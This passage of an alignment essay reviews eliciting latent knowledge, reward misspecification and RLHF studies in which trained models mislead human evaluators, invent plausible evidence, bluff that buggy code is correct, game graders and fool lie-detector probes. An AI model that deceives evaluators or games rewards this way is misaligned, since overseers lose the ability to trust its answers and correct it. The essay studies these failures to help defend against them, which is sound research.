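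A subtler penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute whether the robber takes the diamond before it can finish the video, so a translator can answer from the early stages, whereas a simulator needs the images, which come later. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that read the later stages.

In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After he rigs the camera, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already compute that people won't notice one. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can determine either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes sooner than one that waits to determine whether the diamond is actually safe. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty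 favors the reporter that uses it.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. The group finds it plausible at first sight that even the original plan would work. They chose the strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail on much more capable ones with little warning. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works even in the worst case exists. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

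### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The people watching the vault lack one fact, which makes their ratings less accurate. Lang and colleagues analyse this problem in RLHF by comparing the true value of a system's behaviour with its apparent value to someone who sees only part of that behaviour. They call the difference overestimation error when the apparent value is higher and underestimation error when it is lower.

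They then define two ways training can go wrong, both by comparison with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and people overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy. It shows overjustification if people underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy, but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if she spends her whole hour with her supervisor proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

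In one of their examples, an assistant has installed one software package and may try to install a second. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and not trying is worth 0. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. The assistant can also ask for a long log that proves success, which people find a nuisance. If the nuisance costs 1, the average values are as follows, where "trust" is the probability that the evaluator gives to a successful installation when the log mentions neither success nor failure:

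| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries, with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for work the assistant never did, which is deceptive inflation. Doing nothing is easier than trying, and it also looks safer because trying would sometimes produce a visible error. The suspicious evaluator leads the assistant to produce the long log, which is overjustification. The switch between the two behaviors comes at 30% trust, and the best policy doesn't get the highest score at any level of trust.

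Lang and colleagues prove that one of the two failures must appear whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look equally good. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that her choices follow the usual RLHF formula applied to what she believes. Lang and colleagues regard the second assumption as optimistic.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

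If developers knew the evaluator's level of trust, they could use her ratings to calculate how much she values each outcome. In the example, they can tell from her ratings of other logs that not trying is worth 0. Her 4.5 for the ambiguous log must then equal 0.9 times the value of a successful installation, plus 0.1 times 0, so a success is worth 5. Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants with this correction, and in this example the assistants chose the default log at both levels of trust.

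The correction was less reliable in the example where an assistant can hide error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched the messages off, so the ratings give only an average value for the two cases. The feedback therefore cannot rule out a very high value for success with the messages off. In one test, the assistant still learned to hide errors after the correction. The corrected training found the best policy in another test, which the researchers attributed to luck.

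Nobody can write down what a person believes about every step of a complicated task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing her beliefs by features instead, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Each feature ω has a value R(ω) to her. If λ(ω) is how far the feature is really present and ε(ω) is how far she believes it is, then

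true value = Σ λ(ω)R(ω), and her rating = Σ ε(ω)R(ω).

For the simulated claw that hovered in front of its ball, ε is 1 for grasping and λ is 0. If developers know what the evaluator believed, they can credit her rating to grasping and give the hovering claw nothing. The same equations apply to an evaluator who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a proof who can't tell whether it is correct.

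Some ratings are still ambiguous. Suppose the evaluator cares about a safe diamond and a tidy vault, and believes every video shows both or neither. A rating of 1 could mean that she values the diamond at 1 and tidiness at 0, or the reverse. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes she has seen.

λ is the harder requirement. Before developers can withhold reward from the hovering claw, they have to know that it isn't holding the ball. They can check this in a simulator, but in the vault they don't know what really happened. Lang and Forré suggest building the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, and show that these features needn't match the evaluator's own if a suitable linear translation exists between them. Their work is theoretical, and their proposal to use a pretrained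 model is preliminary. It would work only if the model's representations distinguish what happened from what people would think happened, so developers would still have to solve the problem of choosing between the two reporters.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval has these effects on real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

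They trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for programming, so the reward there was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule agreed with human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.63).

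Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who could program then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
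|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

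The reading models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented after training was more plausible, and included statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Their arguments also contained fewer contradictions after training. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless.

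When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

### Models that never saw the story

The reading result is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. GPT-4o made that estimate by comparing the full and shortened texts. The reward models were given no passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

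When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the version with general preferences using a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. They gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

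They also ran the newer model with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so they concluded that the reward hacking had gone. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a fall in accuracy. If a model's reward rises while it is still guessing, it has learned to please the judge without getting better at answering the questions.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack information. This defense has some merit, since reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour and the evaluators had three minutes. But their paper doesn't mention the missing text, and it presents the training as standard practice, though few developers would deliberately train a model to answer questions about a story it can't read.

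The correction also changes how the experiment relates to the vault. In the vault, the predictor has the information that the diamond is gone, but a model that has seen only a tenth of a story usually lacks the information to answer correctly, so it has no hidden knowledge to elicit. It has learned to write confident answers about a story it mostly hasn't seen.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgements, the other reading setup or the programming experiment. In programming, training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read. The programming result therefore seems more reliable than the reading one, though the size of the effect is doubtful. The critics accept the general danger and note that it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on their users'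 feedback.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In the Marketplace tasks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These are faults of style and emphasis, so the result doesn't show that the model had more accurate information than it gave.

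### Telling the model how reliable its grader is

Developers who can't improve a grader may still know when it is weak. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) put a description of the grader into each training prompt. After training, they describe a strict grader and hope the model will behave as if that grader were scoring it.

In their arithmetic test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and stood for how easily the grader could be flattered. If all values of s are equally likely, the average is 1, so a model that can't see s earns as much on average by always agreeing as by answering honestly. If the model can see s, it has a reason to be honest whenever s is below 1.

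Without the description, the trained models had an average false-positive rate of 47.9%. The rate was 21.6% when they were given a description that set s to zero, a value never used in training. Overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Descriptions that didn't match the actual reward brought no improvement, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the results varied widely, and in three of the nine training runs the model kept the starting model's habit of agreeing.

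A second experiment trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model produced even-handed pairs of responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, did so 82.0% of the time, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

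In both tests, Harris and colleagues knew exactly how the feedback was flawed, and in the arithmetic test about half the training rewards still favoured honesty. A developer who doesn't know which mistakes a grader makes can't describe them. A model told to expect a perfect grader might also simulate the most careful person it can, as the improved human simulator does in the vault example.

### Reading knowledge from a network's internal activity

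Another approach is to look for the truth in a model's internal activity rather than in its answers. Researchers typically train a probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to statements they can't check, much as developers would with the reporter.

Wen and colleagues tried such a probe on their trained model, where it detected mistakes little better than chance. It had detected planted flaws almost perfectly in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write bad code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. They concluded that a method that catches planted deception may miss deception that arises on its own. Alternatively, their small model may have had no internal signal that its answers were wrong. A probe did detect the difference in models that had learned to bluff about logic puzzles, but those models could already distinguish the cases before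 training.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of methods on purpose-built problems. One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It looks for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its opposite always get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so does whatever a character in the prompt believes, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

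When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On a set of political claims, nearly every method's verdicts matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. These methods found the most prominent feature of the text. What people believe is one such feature, and a human simulator would look for it.

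Canavan and colleagues got better results with a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, which they then used to sort safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 50% for guessing. They also combined methods, which helped in places but solved none of the problems reliably. All their tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so the results don't show how well the methods work on the strongest current models.

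*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, that probes generalised reasonably well from limited supervision. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements still ranked true statements above false ones in chats 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The researchers warn that such probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. But they also trained a probe to pick out claims that people of a past era believed, and its direction was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. At least in that case, the network represented what people believe separately from what is true, which a direct translator would need.

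Developers could show a probe's output to the people who grade answers, giving them some of the information they lack. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) closely examines one such detector. Its output mostly tracked whether a response was true but also depended on irrelevant cues, so a person could write a response that fooled it. Once the detector's output affects the reward, training can find such responses too.

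## Reward misspecification or a separate problem

When a model earns full reward by copying, or by telling graders what they already believe, the right repair depends on the cause. If the reward is misspecified, the developer could change the reward function. If the grader lacks information, the developer could provide more. If the rewards were correct but the model learned the wrong thing from them, the developer could keep the rewards and use a wider range of cases.

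### Rewards that don't match what designers want

Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match its designers' actual preferences. They define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting misspecification. Leike and colleagues have a similar category, reward gaming, for cases where the reward function wrongly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

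The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a standard example of reward misspecification. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal. Instead, the trained boat spun in circles collecting power-ups, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues recount in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). The game tracks the boat's position, so a better function could have rewarded progress.

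The argument for treating a copied essay in the same way is that the designers prefer an original essay to a copy, but the reward function gives the copy at least as much reward. The rewards therefore don't correspond to the designers' preferences, which is enough to meet Ngo and colleagues' definition, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

Leike and colleagues also prove that a correct reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which an agent behaves as intended. If H isn't empty, a function could reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H. Any policy that is optimal under that function stays in H with probability 1. A developer whose model cheats must therefore have used a different reward function, and Leike and colleagues say that improving the reward model can in principle solve reward gaming.

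This proof doesn't cover every kind of imitation, because a history records what an agent did and observed but not what happened inside its network. If one agent works out an answer and another recalls it, and both write the same words, their histories are identical. H contains both or neither, so no reward based on histories can favour the agent that worked it out.

A correct reward function exists for the case of an essay that closely resembles a book. It gives zero to any text that resembles a book in the library, but the overseer can't compute it. Similarly, some function rewards exactly the plans that keep the diamond in the vault safe, but people don't know which plans those are. Leike and colleagues recognise this kind of difficulty, saying that a reward model also has to be able to represent the right function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and apply it correctly to new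 cases. They think uncertainty about whether developers can overcome reward gaming in practice may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

The main objection to calling this reward misspecification is that the grader may not receive the information that separates good work from imitation. In that case, the equal-reward result implies that every reward function based on what the grader does receive will fail to separate them. Calling the current function wrong suggests that a developer could fix the problem by rewriting it, which could waste months of work.

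A defender of the misspecification view can reply that designers also choose what the grader receives. A teacher who collects only the answer sheets could also have collected the scrap paper. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model to explain access decisions, their first reward scored only the decision. Adding a score for the reasons made the explanations more faithful, and most engineers would call that addition a correction to the reward function.

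This reply is convincing when the designers had a choice. But they could not have based the reward on a readable account of which books a network has memorised, because nobody knows how to produce one. If leaving out information that no one can obtain counts as misspecification, then every failure of a reward is misspecification by definition, and the label no longer helps a developer choose a repair.

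Developers usually repair misspecified rewards by watching for exploits and correcting them. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a reward model for Atari games on human feedback, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training so that people can notice such exploits and correct the reward model. This works for Atari because people can see that the agent is playing badly, but people who can't recognise a copied essay would keep giving it good ratings.

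### An overseer that lacks information

In Christiano's library example, the owner may know exactly what she wants and the overseer may share her goal, yet the overseer can still give a copy a high mark. Telling the overseer the title of the copied book would change the mark, but stating the goal more carefully wouldn't. On this argument, the specification is correct and the overseer lacks information.

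Christiano has proposed a standard that makes this precise. A reward function can capture people's preferences imperfectly and still be good enough if, whenever two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one people would prefer. This is close to Arbital's condition that the agent can't predict whether its score will be too high or too low.

Under this standard, the same reward function can be adequate for one agent and inadequate for another, depending on what each agent knows. Suppose an overseer gives equal marks to original essays and undetected copies. An agent that can tell which of its own essays resemble existing books can exploit this by copying on purpose, but one that can't tell has no way to exploit it.

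Someone who prefers the word "misspecification" can say that the reward function was always flawed and the less informed agent couldn't exploit the flaw. Ngo and colleagues make the related point that correct specification becomes harder as policies get better at reward hacking. The two sides make the same prediction about both agents but differ over whether to call a flaw that no agent can yet exploit a misspecification.

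#### Ties and reversals

A reward can depart from its designers' preferences by putting a worse policy above a better one, or merely by giving them the same score. Skalse and colleagues provide definitions that separate the two. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under a proxy, the reward that developers use in its place. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

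J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable. Giving two policies the same reward therefore doesn't make a proxy hackable. Even a grader who gives every policy the same mark has an unhackable proxy, although it is useless for training.

A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy. It never reverses a true preference, keeps policies of equal true value tied, and turns at least one true difference into a tie.

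Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preferences. It still isn't a simplification, since it ranks the attic above the kitchen when the owner values them equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

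Small changes in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The same definitions apply to the school test if a pupil's method counts as part of the policy. Suppose the teacher values the pupils as follows:

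| Pupil | True value | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Adds every sum | 1 | 1 |
| Recites twenty memorised answers | 0.2 | 1 |
| Hands in a blank sheet | 0 | 0 |

With only these three pupils, the mark is a simplification because it scores adding and reciting equally and doesn't reverse any rankings. It is therefore unhackable, even though a pupil who can't add gets full marks.

A fourth pupil can add but leaves one of the twenty sums blank, so this pupil's true value and mark are both 0.95. The mark is now hackable because it ranks the reciter above a pupil the teacher would much prefer. By this definition, the tie was harmless only while every honest pupil was perfect or did nothing.

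Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can choose actions at random (stochastic policies), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. A useful proxy therefore cannot keep some of the true reward's preferences between policies and treat the rest as ties.

The pupil example illustrates a simple version of the proof. A pupil who adds every sum with probability λ and otherwise hands in a blank sheet has an average mark and an average true value of λ. The reciter has the same mark as a pupil with λ = 1 but the same true value as a pupil with λ = 0.2. A pupil halfway between, with λ = 0.6, has a lower mark than the reciter but a higher true value, so ranking them by mark reverses their true order. The same argument works whenever the two values of λ differ. If there is no reversal, the two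 values must therefore be equal for every policy, which makes the rankings by mark and by true value identical.

This version covers policies that can pick a course of action at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for policies that choose afresh in each state. They also show that the result still holds if we consider only policies with near-optimal proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic ones. But with a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward.

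Real models make occasional mistakes when they do honest work, so a signal that ties perfect understanding with imitation will usually rank imperfect understanding below imitation. This weakens the idea that a tie is a different kind of fault from a wrong ranking. The theorem means a reward for a narrow task can't be guaranteed to fit people's broader values, since the two will disagree about some pair of policies.

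Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. One reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find the policies involved. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little if the proxy would undervalue that. Skalse and colleagues suggest later work could ignore reversals between policies whose true values are nearly equal.

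*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as a model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

This definition gives no clear answer when policies tie for the highest mark. Suppose the reference pupil adds half the sums and leaves the rest blank, which gives a true value of 0.5. The mark agrees with the true value on every sheet this pupil hands in. The adder and the reciter both get the highest possible mark, but the adder is better than the reference pupil and the reciter is worse. Training on the mark therefore does harm only if it produces the reciter.

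Missing information doesn't explain every case in which a reward favours imitation. The checker for the train puzzles received every submitted rule in full, and in the logic puzzles that stood in for buggy code, the experimenters chose to reward one answer without a proof. Changing the reward function would have been enough to fix both problems.

### Correct rewards and a policy that fails elsewhere

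The reciting pupil answers twenty sums correctly but fails on a twenty-first, which nobody had marked. It is hard to call any of the twenty marks wrong, since each answer was right. The pupil had memorised a list, and the marks were consistent with that as well as with learning to add.

Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a policy that behaved well in training can fail on new cases. In capability misgeneralisation, it acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The reciter is an example of the first, because it is incompetent at new sums. The human simulator in the vault example would be an example of the second, because it would be very good at reporting what people believe, which is the wrong goal.

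The two kinds of failure can need different repairs. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans using learned models of what will happen next and of reward. Better predictions should make the policy more competent. But if its reward model is systematically biased, they could also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. For the same reason, improving a human simulator's model of people would make its answers more convincing without making them more truthful.

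*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward has a mechanical effect, "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", rather than expressing how good an outcome is. On this view, equal marks for adding and reciting strengthen adding in a pupil who adds and reciting in a pupil who recites, without implying that the two are equally good. A developer should therefore ask what the model was doing when it earned each reward. This view fits the experiment in which the same random rewards had different effects on two checkpoints of one model. But whether or not we call it misspecification, a reward that strengthens copying as much as writing is still a poor choice for a developer who wants writing.

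Leike and colleagues have a related concept, the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the trained agent seems to be maximising. The gap can appear even when the reward is correct, for example because rewards are too rare or the agent explores too little. The concept doesn't describe the reciter well, at least on the twenty sums, because the reciter already gets the highest possible mark and more exploration couldn't raise it.

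Some imitation also fails during training. A copied essay is already worthless to the library's owner when the model submits it, and its mark is too high. The same is true when a model bluffs that a buggy program is correct. These failures don't require a new case, so misgeneralisation doesn't explain them.

The vault example is harder to classify because "reward function" can mean either the rewards that people gave in training or the general rule that produced them. Every reward given in training was correct, because people used only scenes they understood. If the reward function is the rewards given, the reporter learned the wrong thing from correct rewards. If it is the rule "reward the answer that a person watching would give", the function was misspecified, because the rule gives the wrong reward when a thief has left a fake diamond. The labels, the network and the failure are the same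 in both descriptions.

A developer can often tell which description is more useful by asking how the grader would have scored the failed output. A teacher would mark the reciter's answer to a new sum wrong, so training on new sums would help. People watching the vault would approve the answer that the fake diamond is real, so training on such scenes would reinforce the mistake.

The same question applies to InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Ngo and colleagues report that it gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this was goal misgeneralisation rather than reward misspecification. That is plausible if the people who rated its outputs would have given those answers low ratings, which researchers could check.

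### The debate about outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers often sort such problems into outer and inner alignment. Evan Hubinger, who helped define the terms, explained them on the alignment research podcast AXRP (2021). Outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function, which training minimises, to what people want. It is separate from what objective the trained model follows internally. The Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* describes inner alignment as the match between the trained model and the objective function used to train it.

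A misspecified reward is a failure of outer alignment, while a model learning the wrong goal from correct rewards is a failure of inner alignment. It is less obvious how to classify the problem of an overseer who lacks information, and Hubinger, Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about this in a series of online comments.

Christiano had written that an overseer could defend itself against an agent's attacks by watching the agent think. Dai asked what would happen if the agent wasn't planning an attack. Training might favour some unrelated line of thought because it happened to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The agent would have no hostile plan for the overseer to notice, since the training process had done the searching for high reward. Dai suggested that this was an outer alignment problem and that Christiano's defence dealt only with inner alignment, though he wasn't sure he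 was using the terms correctly.

Hubinger agreed that the concern was real but thought oversight could help. If training changes a model slowly and continuously, a strengthened version of an earlier model can inspect the later ones. When it finds an attack emerging, developers can go back to just before that point and retrain. Dai doubted that the changes would be slow and continuous, because people can sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight there, and future training methods might do the same.

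They turned out to have different training methods in mind. Hubinger saw informed oversight as a technique for inner alignment, to be combined with amplification for outer alignment. In his picture, a person answers questions with help from the current model, and the model learns to imitate those answers. A second training signal comes from an overseer who inspects the model, to make it transparent and check that it is doing the right thing.

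Dai replied that he had been thinking of reinforcement learning, in which an overseer also scores the answers. He was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version, where a flawed evaluation could affect only the inspection. If developers also used reinforcement learning for the answers, as he believed Christiano planned to, a model could exploit many kinds of flaws in the overseer's scoring.

Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. He added that inspection would still be useful with reinforcement learning. A high reward would show that the overseer liked the answers, but the model might have tricked the overseer, and looking inside the model could rule that out.

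Dai asked whether the problem would remain if developers trained the agent by supervised learning on examples of good answers. Christiano replied that informed oversight would still be necessary for inner alignment but not for outer alignment. Dai then asked whether informed oversight served only to prevent catastrophic behaviour in the worst case, which seemed to have little to do with plagiarised art. Christiano answered, "No, it's also important for getting good behavior from RL."

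These answers are compatible because they apply to different training methods. In supervised learning, the model receives an example of a good answer, so nobody has to judge whether its own answer was original. The overseer needs the model's knowledge only to find out whether it has learned something dangerous. In reinforcement learning, the overseer also needs that knowledge to set the reward, so informed oversight is part of outer alignment as well.

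Dai also asked how informed oversight differed from transparency, the effort to make a model's workings visible. Christiano answered that people use "transparency" for many techniques with different goals, and that a solution to his problem might not look like any of them. He used a separate name because he thought the goals were worth distinguishing. One goal is to learn what an agent knows in order to judge its behaviour. Another is to find the conditions under which it would behave differently. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is about failures of this second kind, in which a model performs well on its training distribution but behaves unacceptably on some other input.

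Hubinger and Christiano still disagreed about whether developers can do without reinforcement learning. Christiano had said that he didn't see how supervised learning alone could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning added no value. Dai later questioned this. People usually choose reinforcement learning because nobody can demonstrate the task, judging is easier than demonstrating, or they want the system to outperform the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply if an amplified overseer could already give answers as good as developers wanted. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which makes the outer half of the problem hard to avoid in practice.

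Some researchers no longer find the division useful. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes what it presents as the field's default view, which is that either inner alignment matters more than outer alignment, or the distinction is poor and everything depends on whether models generalise correctly. On this view, scalable oversight is the only useful kind of outer alignment research left. Someone who accepted this could easily overlook plagiarism, where the model doesn't generalise badly and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't help.

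### Five cases and three remedies

The practical test of a classification is whether its remedy works. The table applies each remedy to five kinds of imitation.

| Case | Change the reward function | Give the overseer more information | Test more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied text:** a model takes an analysis from a book | Pay more for originality. Fails if the overseer can't detect copies | Show the overseer the book. Works | Set new topics. Fails, since the model can copy again |
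| **Listed labels:** a model names the eastbound trains and gives no rule | Score the answer after renaming the trains. Works for lists of names | The checker already has the whole answer | Run the answer on unseen trains. Works |
| **Unchecked verdict:** a model calls a buggy program "correct" | Pay more for working counterexamples. Works within limits | Find evidence that the program is correct or buggy. Works where such evidence exists | Add more programs. Fails while bluffing pays better |
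| **Human simulator:** a model reports what people would believe | Penalise signs of simulation. Proposed penalties have counterexamples | Tell people what the model knows. No one has a reliable method | Add harder scenes. Fails if people mislabel them |
| **Passed exam:** a model defines a concept but misapplies it | Give marks for using the concept. Helps | Show the examiner how the model reached its answer. May help | Ask new kinds of question. Works |

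More information is the best remedy for both the copied text and the human simulator, but it is much easier to get for the copied text. A better search engine might find the book it was copied from, but the fact that the diamond is gone may exist only in the predictor's internal activity, where nobody has labelled it.

The unchecked verdict is the clearest misspecification. The trained models could still tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart internally, but they gave the answer that earned more reward, and changing the reward amounts changed the result. Developers have fewer options with real software, because no set of tests can prove that a program is correct.

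Running more tests on a program gives the checker more information about that program. Training on more programs gives the model more cases, but the checker remains as easy to fool as before. A developer who treats these as the same remedy may spend money on more programs, which won't fix the problem.

The passed exam fits misspecification least well. Mancoridis and colleagues used their questions to evaluate models, not to train them, so there was no reward function to misspecify. The models' definitions were usually correct and deserved their marks. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from a good definition that the model could use the concept. If a developer then trained a model on definitions alone to improve its use of concepts, the reward would also be misspecified.

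### Where the disagreement is only about words

In the train puzzles, renaming the trains changes the function that computes the reward. It also tests the answer on cases that the model didn't see. People would write the same few lines of code whether they called the original failure misspecification or a failure to generalise. Arunkumar and colleagues' extra score for reasons can also be described as either a new reward function or more information for the checker.

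Disagreements about ties can also be verbal. Two people could agree about every pupil but disagree about whether a mark is faulty because they use different definitions. A mark that doesn't distinguish adding from reciting is at least partly misspecified under Ngo and colleagues' definition, because the teacher cares about the difference. The same mark is unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition if the only pupils are the three in the first table.

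Other disagreements are about facts. If the overseer has no way to find the source, the claim that a better-written reward would stop a model from plagiarising is false under any definition of misspecification. A developer can check for this mistake before choosing a remedy. If the present grader would reject the bad output whenever it came up, training on more cases should help. If the grader would accept it but a more careful grader with the same information would not, the reward function needs to change. If even a perfect grader with that information would accept it, the developer has to find more information.

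Skalse and colleagues conclude that when a developer can't find a reward that rules out hacking, the developer has to prevent it by restricting the available policies or limiting how hard training optimises the reward. They also recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. But if a model may be copying, validation helps only if evaluators can use information that the training signal left out.
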